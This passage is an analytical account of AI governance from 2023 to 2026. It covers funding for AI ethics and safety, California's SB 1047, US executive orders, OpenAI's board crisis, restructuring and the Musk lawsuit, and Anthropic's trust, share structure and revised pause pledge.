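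Groups working on present harms needed the money. In its *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), the European AI & Society Fund described the organisations it supported as small and financially precarious. They relied heavily on three funders: Open Society, Bosch and Luminate. Many expected to cut back or stop their AI work without further grants. In the United States, a programme manager at MacArthur thought interest in funding work against AI bias was already receding. But foundations told the European fund that excitement over ChatGPT was helping them make the case for such work. Weak funding for AI ethics was therefore a problem, but it had causes other than Open Philanthropy's generosity to AI safety.

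The AI safety and AI ethics research communities remain largely separate. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and looked at who wrote with whom. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one community, compared with the roughly half expected if researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to community. Most of the links between the two communities depended on 5% of the papers.

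The study sorted papers into safety and ethics by keyword, and about half of the authors with two or more papers had used both vocabularies, so the divide may be less sharp than the 83% suggests. Researchers also tend to write with people who use the same methods, so the pattern cannot show that the communities dislike each other or that donors divided them.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would remove the boundary by defining safety research as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is a biased hiring tool or a terrorist attack. They argue that labels matter because they influence whom governments invite as experts. A broader label would probably lead governments to invite more people, but a donor would still have to decide how much to spend on each kind of harm.

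### Ties to the AI companies

The second charge was that the donors' policies would protect companies they had an interest in. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on its board. Matheny was a trustee of the body that would help choose Anthropic's directors. Raji feared that licences would entrench a few large companies, because only they could afford to comply.

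Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden only rich companies, not start-ups. He added that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic. Levine's argument about start-ups works for a high threshold like the one in Biden's order, but it is weaker for licences, since a start-up that grew large enough to challenge the leaders would need the government's permission. The companies also disagreed about licensing. Altman asked Congress for it in May 2023, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June because it looked like "picking winners".

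### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. Encode Justice began in 2020 by fighting a California plan to let algorithms help decide who stays in jail before trial. The coalition therefore included people from both sides of the dispute over present and future harms.

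The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. The developer of such a model would have had to do the following:

- write a safety plan, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year
- be able to shut down every copy under its control
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as a cyberattack
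- report safety incidents within 72 hours and protect employees who warned of danger

The bill would have let California's attorney general sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm, the first penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million for a $100 million training run. The bill would also have started work on a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

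OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill could drive talent out of the state. Moving would not have helped a developer much, because the bill covered any company doing business in California. Start-ups had little to fear directly because of the $100 million threshold. The better objection concerned models whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's. Someone could cheaply modify such a model and cause a disaster, and the original developer might be held responsible. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that developers would stop publishing their models.

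Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener accepted many of them. He dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but said it wasn't certain. Musk, Bengio and more than 100 employees of leading AI companies supported the bill. Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. Both houses of the legislature passed it by wide margins in August.

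Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, California's main measure against AI catastrophe, on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, although a small model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used for sensitive decisions. AI ethics researchers had long made the second point. In the previous month, Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills, including measures on present harms, such as faked images, and on the disclosure of training data.

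Three of the richest companies opposed SB 1047, which also weakens the theory that safety rules benefited the leading labs. It does not refute Raji, who objected to licences, because the bill did not require any. Donor-funded groups had got the bill through the legislature, but they could not persuade Governor Newsom to sign it while the companies and senior members of his own party were urging him to refuse. Newsom asked Li and other experts to advise him on an alternative, and their report influenced a later, milder state law.

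### After January 2025

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty to report large training runs after less than 15 months. An executive order had been the quickest way for the donors' allies to put their ideas into force, but it was also the easiest for an opponent to undo. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring regular reports, but it never finished the rule.

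Both institutes survived under new names. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Britain's had become the AI Security Institute that February, and the government announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Critics such as Deepak P. had already warned that official "safety" work left little room for work on discrimination. The British institute continued its work on weapons and cyberattacks, which suited the funders who had worried most about catastrophe.

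The Trump administration later returned to testing advanced models. Transformer's *Why the executive order debacle matters* reports that in May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order about three hours before the ceremony. That version of the order would have given the government 90 days to examine new models before release, if companies agreed. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had reportedly complained to him.

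In June, Trump signed a version of the order with a 30-day preview. In KIOS's *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government review* (2026), Alondra Nelson, a former Biden science adviser, attributes the change in position to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find security flaws very quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order.

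Trump's order has no computation threshold. According to *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Companies can refuse to take part, whereas Biden's order required them to report to the government.

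## Who controls OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

The board of OpenAI's charity dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive on 17 November 2023, and he returned to the job five days later. OpenAI then spent two years trying to change what the charity could do, and Elon Musk asked a court to reverse the result.

### The board before the crisis

OpenAI's sitting directors filled any vacancy on the board, since a charity has no shareholders to elect directors. Under bylaws from 2016, a majority could also remove another director in writing, without a meeting or warning. Only a court or a state attorney general could overrule the board.

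The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd all left that year. Their departures made Altman easier to remove, because a majority now required four votes instead of five. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever remained, along with three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of CSET, formerly of Open Philanthropy, who had joined the board in 2021, the year Holden Karnofsky left it.

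Sutskever had come to distrust Altman, who reduced Sutskever's role in October. At the directors' request, Sutskever and others compiled about 70 pages of internal messages and documents. The group accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying to executives and the board, particularly about safety.

Toner explained the decision publicly in May 2024. She said Altman had not told the board about the release of ChatGPT or his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said two executives had complained to the directors of "psychological abuse" and sent them screenshots. If this is accurate, the directors could not do their job, since a part-time board knows little about a company beyond what its chief executive tells it.

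### Five days in November

At about noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman on a video call. Half an hour later they announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned that day, as did three senior researchers. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, got almost no notice.

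On Saturday, Microsoft and several investment funds pressed for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign and reinstate him, but let the deadline for a deal pass. Meanwhile, staff were told in an internal memo that "malfeasance" was not the reason the board had fired Altman.

Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Altman's side wanted a new board that would clear him of wrongdoing. The directors instead hired Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch. They had also approached Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, about a possible merger of the two companies, but he refused.

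On Monday, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. In a letter to the board, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to resign unless the directors did. Sutskever signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and Altman returned on Wednesday 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the economist Lawrence Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined him. Taylor became chairman. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, and he accepted an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 the firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but OpenAI never published a full report. Altman rejoined the board that month with three new directors.

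### A weak safeguard or a badly run dismissal?

The directors had complete formal authority, but within days they lost to people who had none. OpenAI's value lay in its staff, who could leave, and in its access to Microsoft's computers. Once Microsoft offered Altman a job, the directors had to choose between reinstating him and governing a company with almost no staff. The 2019 structure had also given employees a financial reason to want him back. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale at risk. This is good evidence that a charity cannot easily control a company whose staff and main supplier both profit from its growth.

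The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They accused Altman of dishonesty without giving an example, so employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a board that would not explain itself. They had not secured Microsoft's support or found a permanent successor. Murati, whom they had put in charge, soon tried to rehire Altman. Toner's complaints might have persuaded some staff, but she did not make them public until six months later.

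The board's poor handling of Altman's dismissal probably explains why the staff turned against it so quickly. But the safeguard would have been weak even with a more careful board, because any board that dismissed Altman would have needed most of the staff to stay and Microsoft to keep supplying computing power. Such a board might have secured their cooperation, without being able to force it.

Because of the crisis, Open Philanthropy's circle also lost most of the influence it had hoped to gain with its $30 million grant in 2017. None of the directors who joined in 2023 and March 2024 came from the AI safety field.

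### The plan to separate the company from the charity

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure* traces OpenAI's effort to restructure to Altman's removal and return. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not complete the restructuring within two years.

OpenAI published its plan in December 2024. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, and the charity would hire its own staff and give to health care, education and science. The charity would become a minority shareholder with no special rights, so if it thought the company was about to release a dangerous system, it would have no more power to intervene than any other investor.

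EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of Californian charities, objected, and so did former employees. In April 2025 many of them signed an open letter from Not For Private Gain, a campaign to keep the charity in control of OpenAI. The letter asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Twelve former employees also filed a brief in support of Musk, who had been suing OpenAI since 2024. Meta, a rival AI developer with commercial reasons to slow OpenAI, had also written to California's attorney general.

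Musk also tried to buy control. On 10 February 2025 a group of investors he led offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later, and OpenAI afterwards called it a sham. Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI gave up its conversion.

Sincere or not, the bid made the conversion harder to justify. The press had reported the previous month that the charity would get a stake worth about $30 billion. It would have been hard to call that a fair price for giving up control when a bidder had just offered more than three times as much.

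### How the law protects a charity's assets

A charity has no owners, so nobody may take its assets as profit. It can sell them, but it has to get a fair price and spend the proceeds on its purpose. When Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, became a commercial company in the 1990s, the state made sure that more than $3 billion went to two new health foundations.

Beneficiaries usually cannot enforce these rules themselves, so a public official does. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state, wherever they are registered. OpenAI is registered in Delaware and headquartered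 in San Francisco, so it needed to satisfy both attorneys general.

The critics' best argument against the December plan was that even full value for its shares might not be enough to protect the charity's purpose. A health charity that sells a hospital can spend the money on patients elsewhere, but OpenAI's charity exists to make sure that AGI benefits humanity. Control of a leading lab may be worth more for that purpose than any sum of money, since no amount of grants would let the charity stop another company from releasing a dangerous system.

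On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. Jennings says she and Bonta had pushed for the change. They then spent almost six months negotiating the details.

### The subpoenas

During those negotiations OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. They included the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, the youth group Encode and a small watchdog called the Midas Project. OpenAI issued the subpoenas through its lawsuit with Musk, since either side in a lawsuit can demand relevant evidence from outsiders.

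A sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, with a subpoena from OpenAI at home during dinner. OpenAI asked about any links to Musk, and also for Calvin's private messages about a California AI safety bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring.

OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that it was reasonable to ask who was paying for it. That is a fair question in a lawsuit between competitors, and Musk had funded the Future of Life Institute ten years earlier. But a list of journalists would reveal very little about who paid the Midas Project, and messages about a state bill had little to do with the restructuring. Encode and the Midas Project both said Musk did not fund them.

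Calvin refused to hand over the messages, and he says OpenAI did not pursue the matter. Even so, a small nonprofit has to pay a lawyer to answer a subpoena, while the cost to OpenAI is trivial. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that this "doesn't seem great".

### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI signed its agreement with California on 27 October 2025, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection the next day. Each state's attorney general agreed not to oppose the restructuring as long as OpenAI kept its promises, but neither document is a court judgment. The charity took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group.

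The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the most detailed comparison of the old and new structures. The statement comes from the critics' side, as Calvin is one of its four authors, but it credits OpenAI with several improvements.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints those who run the company | The charity's board governs it directly | Shareholders | The Foundation alone |
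| Who can remove them | The charity's board | Shareholders | The Foundation, or two-thirds of shareholders, who can remove at most a third of the directors in any 12 months |
| What comes first | The charity's mission | Directors balance mission and profit | The mission in safety and security decisions, a balance in everything else |
| The charity's share | About 2% (press reports), plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion, or 9–19% (press reports) | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

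Employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47%, according to The American Bazaar. Investors' profits are no longer capped. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the old caps or the new warrant to show whether the Foundation gained or lost by the exchange.

The two attorneys general secured the following safety conditions:

- When they decide safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
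- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require changes to a system or halt its release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits only on the Foundation's board. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives all the information its directors get.
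- Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not also sit on the company's board.

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) adds other duties. The first is to keep its headquarters in California, which benefits the state's economy more than humanity. The company must also report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. Bonta can hire experts to examine such a deal at the Foundation's expense. The notice period gives him time to go to court, but not a veto.

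### Whether the Foundation really has control

The usefulness of the Foundation's right to appoint the company's directors depends on who sits on the Foundation's board, which still chooses its own members. When the restructuring closed, everyone on that board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the directors could in effect appoint and dismiss themselves. They must attend annual training on their separate duties, but training cannot make them an independent check on their own decisions. Even if two of the Foundation's directors did not sit on the company's board, those who did would still have a large majority.

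Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. He overlooks the board's attempt to do so in November 2023, though the failure of that attempt supports his conclusion better than the lack of evidence he cites.

Shareholders also gained a limited power to remove directors in 2025. Removal takes two-thirds of the vote, so if every share has one vote and the Foundation uses its 26% to defend a director, 90% of the remaining votes must go against that director. That percentage will fall as the Foundation's stake shrinks, and a director who expects such a vote may hesitate to put safety ahead of profit.

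The Foundation's special voting rights may also protect OpenAI's management. Not For Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI considered such rights in February 2025 to fend off Musk's bid. Directors who sit on both boards can use these rights to block a hostile buyer, whatever they think of the mission.

The safety committee's veto is the strongest part of the deal. It applies to specific decisions, and an attorney general can go to court if the Foundation's directors misuse it for commercial reasons. But the public cannot tell exactly how far it extends, because OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document that sets out the committee's powers. A few part-time directors will also struggle to check thousands of engineers unless the committee has expert staff. The warrant gives the Foundation a further reason to favour speed, since it pays out only if OpenAI's share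 price rises more than tenfold.

The charity clearly has less power than it did under the old structure, when it could overrule the company on anything, but much more than it would have had under the December 2024 plan. The attorneys general deserve most of the credit for that improvement. Donor-funded groups had no power to stop the conversion, but they could give the two attorneys general detailed legal arguments and show them that many people objected.

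### A smaller share of a more valuable company

The Foundation's stake has grown in value but shrunk as a share of the company. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) put the stake at more than $180 billion, after investors valued the company at $730 billion before their new investment. By the time the round closed on 31 March, investors had committed $122 billion, bringing the company's valuation to $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026). If the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its 26% stake fell to about 22% (26 × 730 / 852 = 22.3).

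This dilution does not affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors, but it makes them easier to remove. With the Foundation at 22%, removing a director it supports would take about 86% of the other shareholders' votes.

In November 2026, TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* described talks to raise a further $30 billion, which could value OpenAI at more than $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, the Foundation's stake would be worth roughly $300 billion on paper, but the Foundation could not sell it all at once without lowering the share price.

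### Musk v. Altman

Musk first sued in a California court in February 2024, dropped that case, and sued again in federal court in August. He argued that Altman and Brockman had taken money given to a charity for the benefit of humanity and used it to build a business that enriched them and Microsoft. His main claims were breach of charitable trust (using donated money for something other than its agreed purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping gains one has no right to). OpenAI countersued in April 2025, accusing him of trying to slow a competitor.

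Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman removed and the 2025 restructuring reversed, according to The Free Press Journal. Shortly before the trial, he asked the court to award any damages to OpenAI's charity instead of to him. This made his case look less selfish, but he still owned xAI, which would have benefited if its rival had lost its chief executive and investors.

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk testified for three days and said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. Asked under cross-examination whether xAI had trained its model, Grok, on the output of OpenAI's models, he answered "Partly". Nadella testified that Musk had never told him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment.

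OpenAI's lawyers denied any binding promise to remain purely a nonprofit, as International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* reports. They also argued that OpenAI needed more capital than donors could supply. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that they also said Musk had supported commercial structures while he was still involved. His 2017 emails, in which he asked for a majority of the shares in a for-profit OpenAI, support this claim.

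Musk's side called Stuart Russell as a witness, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. The jury therefore did not consider the danger that had drawn many early supporters to OpenAI. The judge called the whole trial "a giant irony" when the lawyers accused each other of misleading the jury on the last day of testimony.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge could have rejected it, but she adopted it immediately and dismissed his claims.

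The law allows three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk sued in August 2024, so International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives August 2021 and August 2022 as the cut-off dates for these counts. The cut-off for the third count was November 2021, three years before Musk added Microsoft to the case. Jurors found that any harm to him had come before these dates. Their finding is easy to believe, since OpenAI publicly created its capped-profit company in 2019 and Musk complained on Twitter in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

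The court did not decide whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. OpenAI's lead lawyer said the verdict proved that the case was an attempt to sabotage a competitor, while Musk called the verdict a technicality. Musk is closer to the truth about what the jury decided, but he goes too far when he says the only open question is when Altman and Brockman stole a charity, because nobody has proved in court that they did.

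The attorneys general agreed not to object to a new structure, but they too left open whether OpenAI had always kept its promises. Bonta relied on information from OpenAI, and the agreement expressly reserves all his rights, so he can still act if that information turns out to be false.

Musk said after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, International Business Times Australia reported an appeal in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

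### What a share listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026, three weeks after the verdict. Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), in *OpenAI files for IPO*, quote the company as saying "it may be a while" before it lists. According to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, a Russian summary of a Reuters report, OpenAI later put off its plans. In November, Brockman said he thought the company would be ready to list in 2027.

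A stock market listing would not end the Foundation's right to appoint directors, but it would bring in many shareholders who care mainly about returns and could vote to remove directors. California's agreement does not require notice of a listing unless the listing changes control or the Foundation's rights.

A stock market listing would also let more shareholders sue over OpenAI's mission. While a public benefit corporation is private, Delaware law requires shareholders to hold 2% of its shares before they can bring such a suit, which at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion is about $17 billion of stock. Once the company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough, which a well-funded nonprofit could afford. The suit would be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would have made the same choice.

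## Anthropic's investors, trust and charitable pledges, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, before OpenAI. Its seven founders left OpenAI in 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, and started the company the next year. They are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust that elects directors, and no charity controls it. Its founders have promised to give away most of their wealth.

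### Why the founders chose a company

Amodei had run research at OpenAI and disagreed with its leaders about how to develop AI safely. He later said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that he preferred to pursue his own with people he trusted. He and his colleagues could have done that by starting a research charity instead of a rival company, and donors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn would probably have funded it.

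Anthropic's founders thought a charity could not study the AI systems that mattered for safety. In a 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic argued that some dangers may appear only in very capable models and that some safety methods work only on such models. One of these methods is constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. Weak models do this badly. On this argument, a safety lab needs large models, and investors and products to pay for them.

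The founders also wanted to influence other developers through what Amodei calls a "race to the top". A lab with a leading model can show that a safety measure is affordable, and rivals may then copy it because customers, staff or governments ask them to.

The founders were right about the cost. Anthropic's first funding round raised $124 million in 2021, almost as much as the roughly $135 million OpenAI has ever raised in donations. Its second raised $580 million in 2022. No group of donors has ever offered an AI lab anything close to what the listing raised, which was $93.5 billion according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*, which relays a CNBC report.

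The evidence on whether Anthropic has influenced other AI companies is mixed. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. They may have been copying Anthropic, but the British government had also asked the leading labs for such policies before its Bletchley Park summit.

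Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its AI model, in spring 2022 but kept it for research instead of releasing it. This restraint delayed the commercial race by a few months at most, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, adding a team usually makes every team take more risks. To make AI development safer overall, Anthropic therefore has to reduce the danger through its research and example by more than it adds by competing, and nobody has measured either effect.

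### What happened to the early investors' stakes

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Tallinn said in 2023 that he was glad to see a lab that cared about safety but worried about adding to the number of labs. It is unclear how much of the company he still owns. A company that lists its shares has to name its directors, top executives, anyone selling in the offering and holders of more than 5%, but not every early backer.

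According to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, an undisclosed nonprofit now holds Moskovitz and Tuna's stake. The stake is probably worth several times the $500 million estimated in November 2025. The couple no longer profit from it personally, but outsiders cannot check who decides what the nonprofit does with the shares.

Sam Bankman-Fried's companies provided about $500 million of Anthropic's 2022 funding round. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish account of the listing's effect on charity, names the investors as the exchange FTX and its sister firm Alameda Research. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the stake, then roughly 8% of Anthropic, in two sales in 2024. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the proceeds at $884 million, which covers only the first sale. The second brought in about $450 million. The money went to FTX's creditors.

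At Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, an 8% stake would be worth $120 billion. Later share issues would have reduced the percentage, but even 2% would be worth $30 billion, far more than donors have ever given to AI safety. Charities never had a good claim to the shares, because Bankman-Fried had used customers' money for his investments. On paper, though, AI safety lost more when FTX's managers sold them than when FTX's grant fund collapsed.

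Much larger investors followed. Augment reports that Amazon has committed up to $33 billion, some of it conditional on milestones. Business partners like Amazon mostly hold non-voting shares, so their influence comes from the computing and sales that Anthropic depends on.

### How the trust works

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 because it thought a public benefit corporation's directors needed to answer to someone other than shareholders. Five trustees with no financial interest in the company control a special share, called Class T. The share let them elect one director at first and then, in stages, a majority of the board.

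The first trustees were Jason Matheny of RAND; Paul Christiano; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures; Kanika Bahl, who ran the global health charity Evidence Action; and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Most of them came from the circle around effective altruist donors. Matheny and Christiano left within a year.

More recent trustees come from the American establishment. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, has since joined, and Anthropic expects him to help it anticipate AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Shah now chairs the trust. Cuéllar and Bernanke have less reason to fear a quarrel with a chief executive, but neither can replace the technical knowledge of Christiano, the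 only AI researcher among the original five trustees.

Shareholders can change the arrangement. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an explanation of the trust's legal design, describes three ways to amend it:

- The trustees and the shareholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority.
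- A large enough majority of shareholders can make a change without the trustees' consent.

The last of these protects investors against trustees who behave badly. The majority it requires rises over time because Anthropic expected to need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

This override is the main reason to doubt the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical reading of the public documents, finds no evidence that the trustees could do anything the shareholders opposed. The trustees may also avoid decisions they know investors could punish them for, and outsiders would not notice. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's even though a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end it.

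### What the listing documents add

On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, called the trust opaque and reported that its terms were undisclosed. Anthropic filed its public prospectus four days later. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the share structure with those of Meta, Musk's companies and the *New York Times*. The table below uses the description in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

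| Share class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the founders control | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

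The founders also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is roughly a tenth of the company, so the Class F share gives them about five times as many votes as their economic stake alone would. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), selling more Class A shares does not dilute this majority. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F share generally follows the Class A shareholders' votes.

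The trust has less power over the board than most summaries suggest. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust directly elects three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold a majority of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove them. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, and the founders are likely to control it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing.

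If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they could not dismiss him themselves and would need four directors to do it. They could replace their own three directors at will, but if the seventh director supported Amodei, the committee could refuse to let the trust remove that director. The trust can therefore get its way only when the seventh director agrees with it or the founders are divided.

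The founders' 50.1% may also protect the trust. If the 50.1% counts towards the majority needed to change the trust, outside investors cannot abolish the trust without the founders' help, though the founders and the largest investors could still abolish it together. Anthropic's filing covers what would happen if the Class T share ceased to exist, which Anthropic says would preserve flexibility. After most of the founders have gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year, so a hostile buyer would need at least two elections to replace most of them.

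Anthropic's trust is more independent than the OpenAI Foundation, because its trustees do not sit on Anthropic's board, while most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. But the trust is weaker. The Foundation can replace every director of OpenAI Group, whereas the trustees need the founders' cooperation to fill the deciding seat on Anthropic's board.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Head Topics' source that the trust can hold Anthropic to account only up to a point. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit is expensive. Anthropic's IPO filing identifies who can pause a release. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) wants investors to ask whether those people could still do so after the company had missed a revenue target.

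### The pledge to pause

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements for them. It dropped that promise in a new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead promised to publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on its models' risks.

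Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that no one would benefit if Anthropic stopped on its own while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that no company could provide some of the strictest safeguards by itself, such as security against a major state's hackers. OpenAI, its main rival, had already adopted a similar exception in April 2025, reserving the right to relax its own requirements if another lab released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

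In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a careful team racing two reckless ones rarely wins and hardly reduces the chance of disaster, which partly supports Kaplan. A lab that pauses also loses income it could have spent on safety research.

Critics reply that competition was the reason for having the pledge. A lab with a comfortable lead can pause without falling behind, so a promise matters most when a rival is close. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, told *Time* that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic had also wanted its policy to be an example to rivals, but by 2026 it was following their policies instead.

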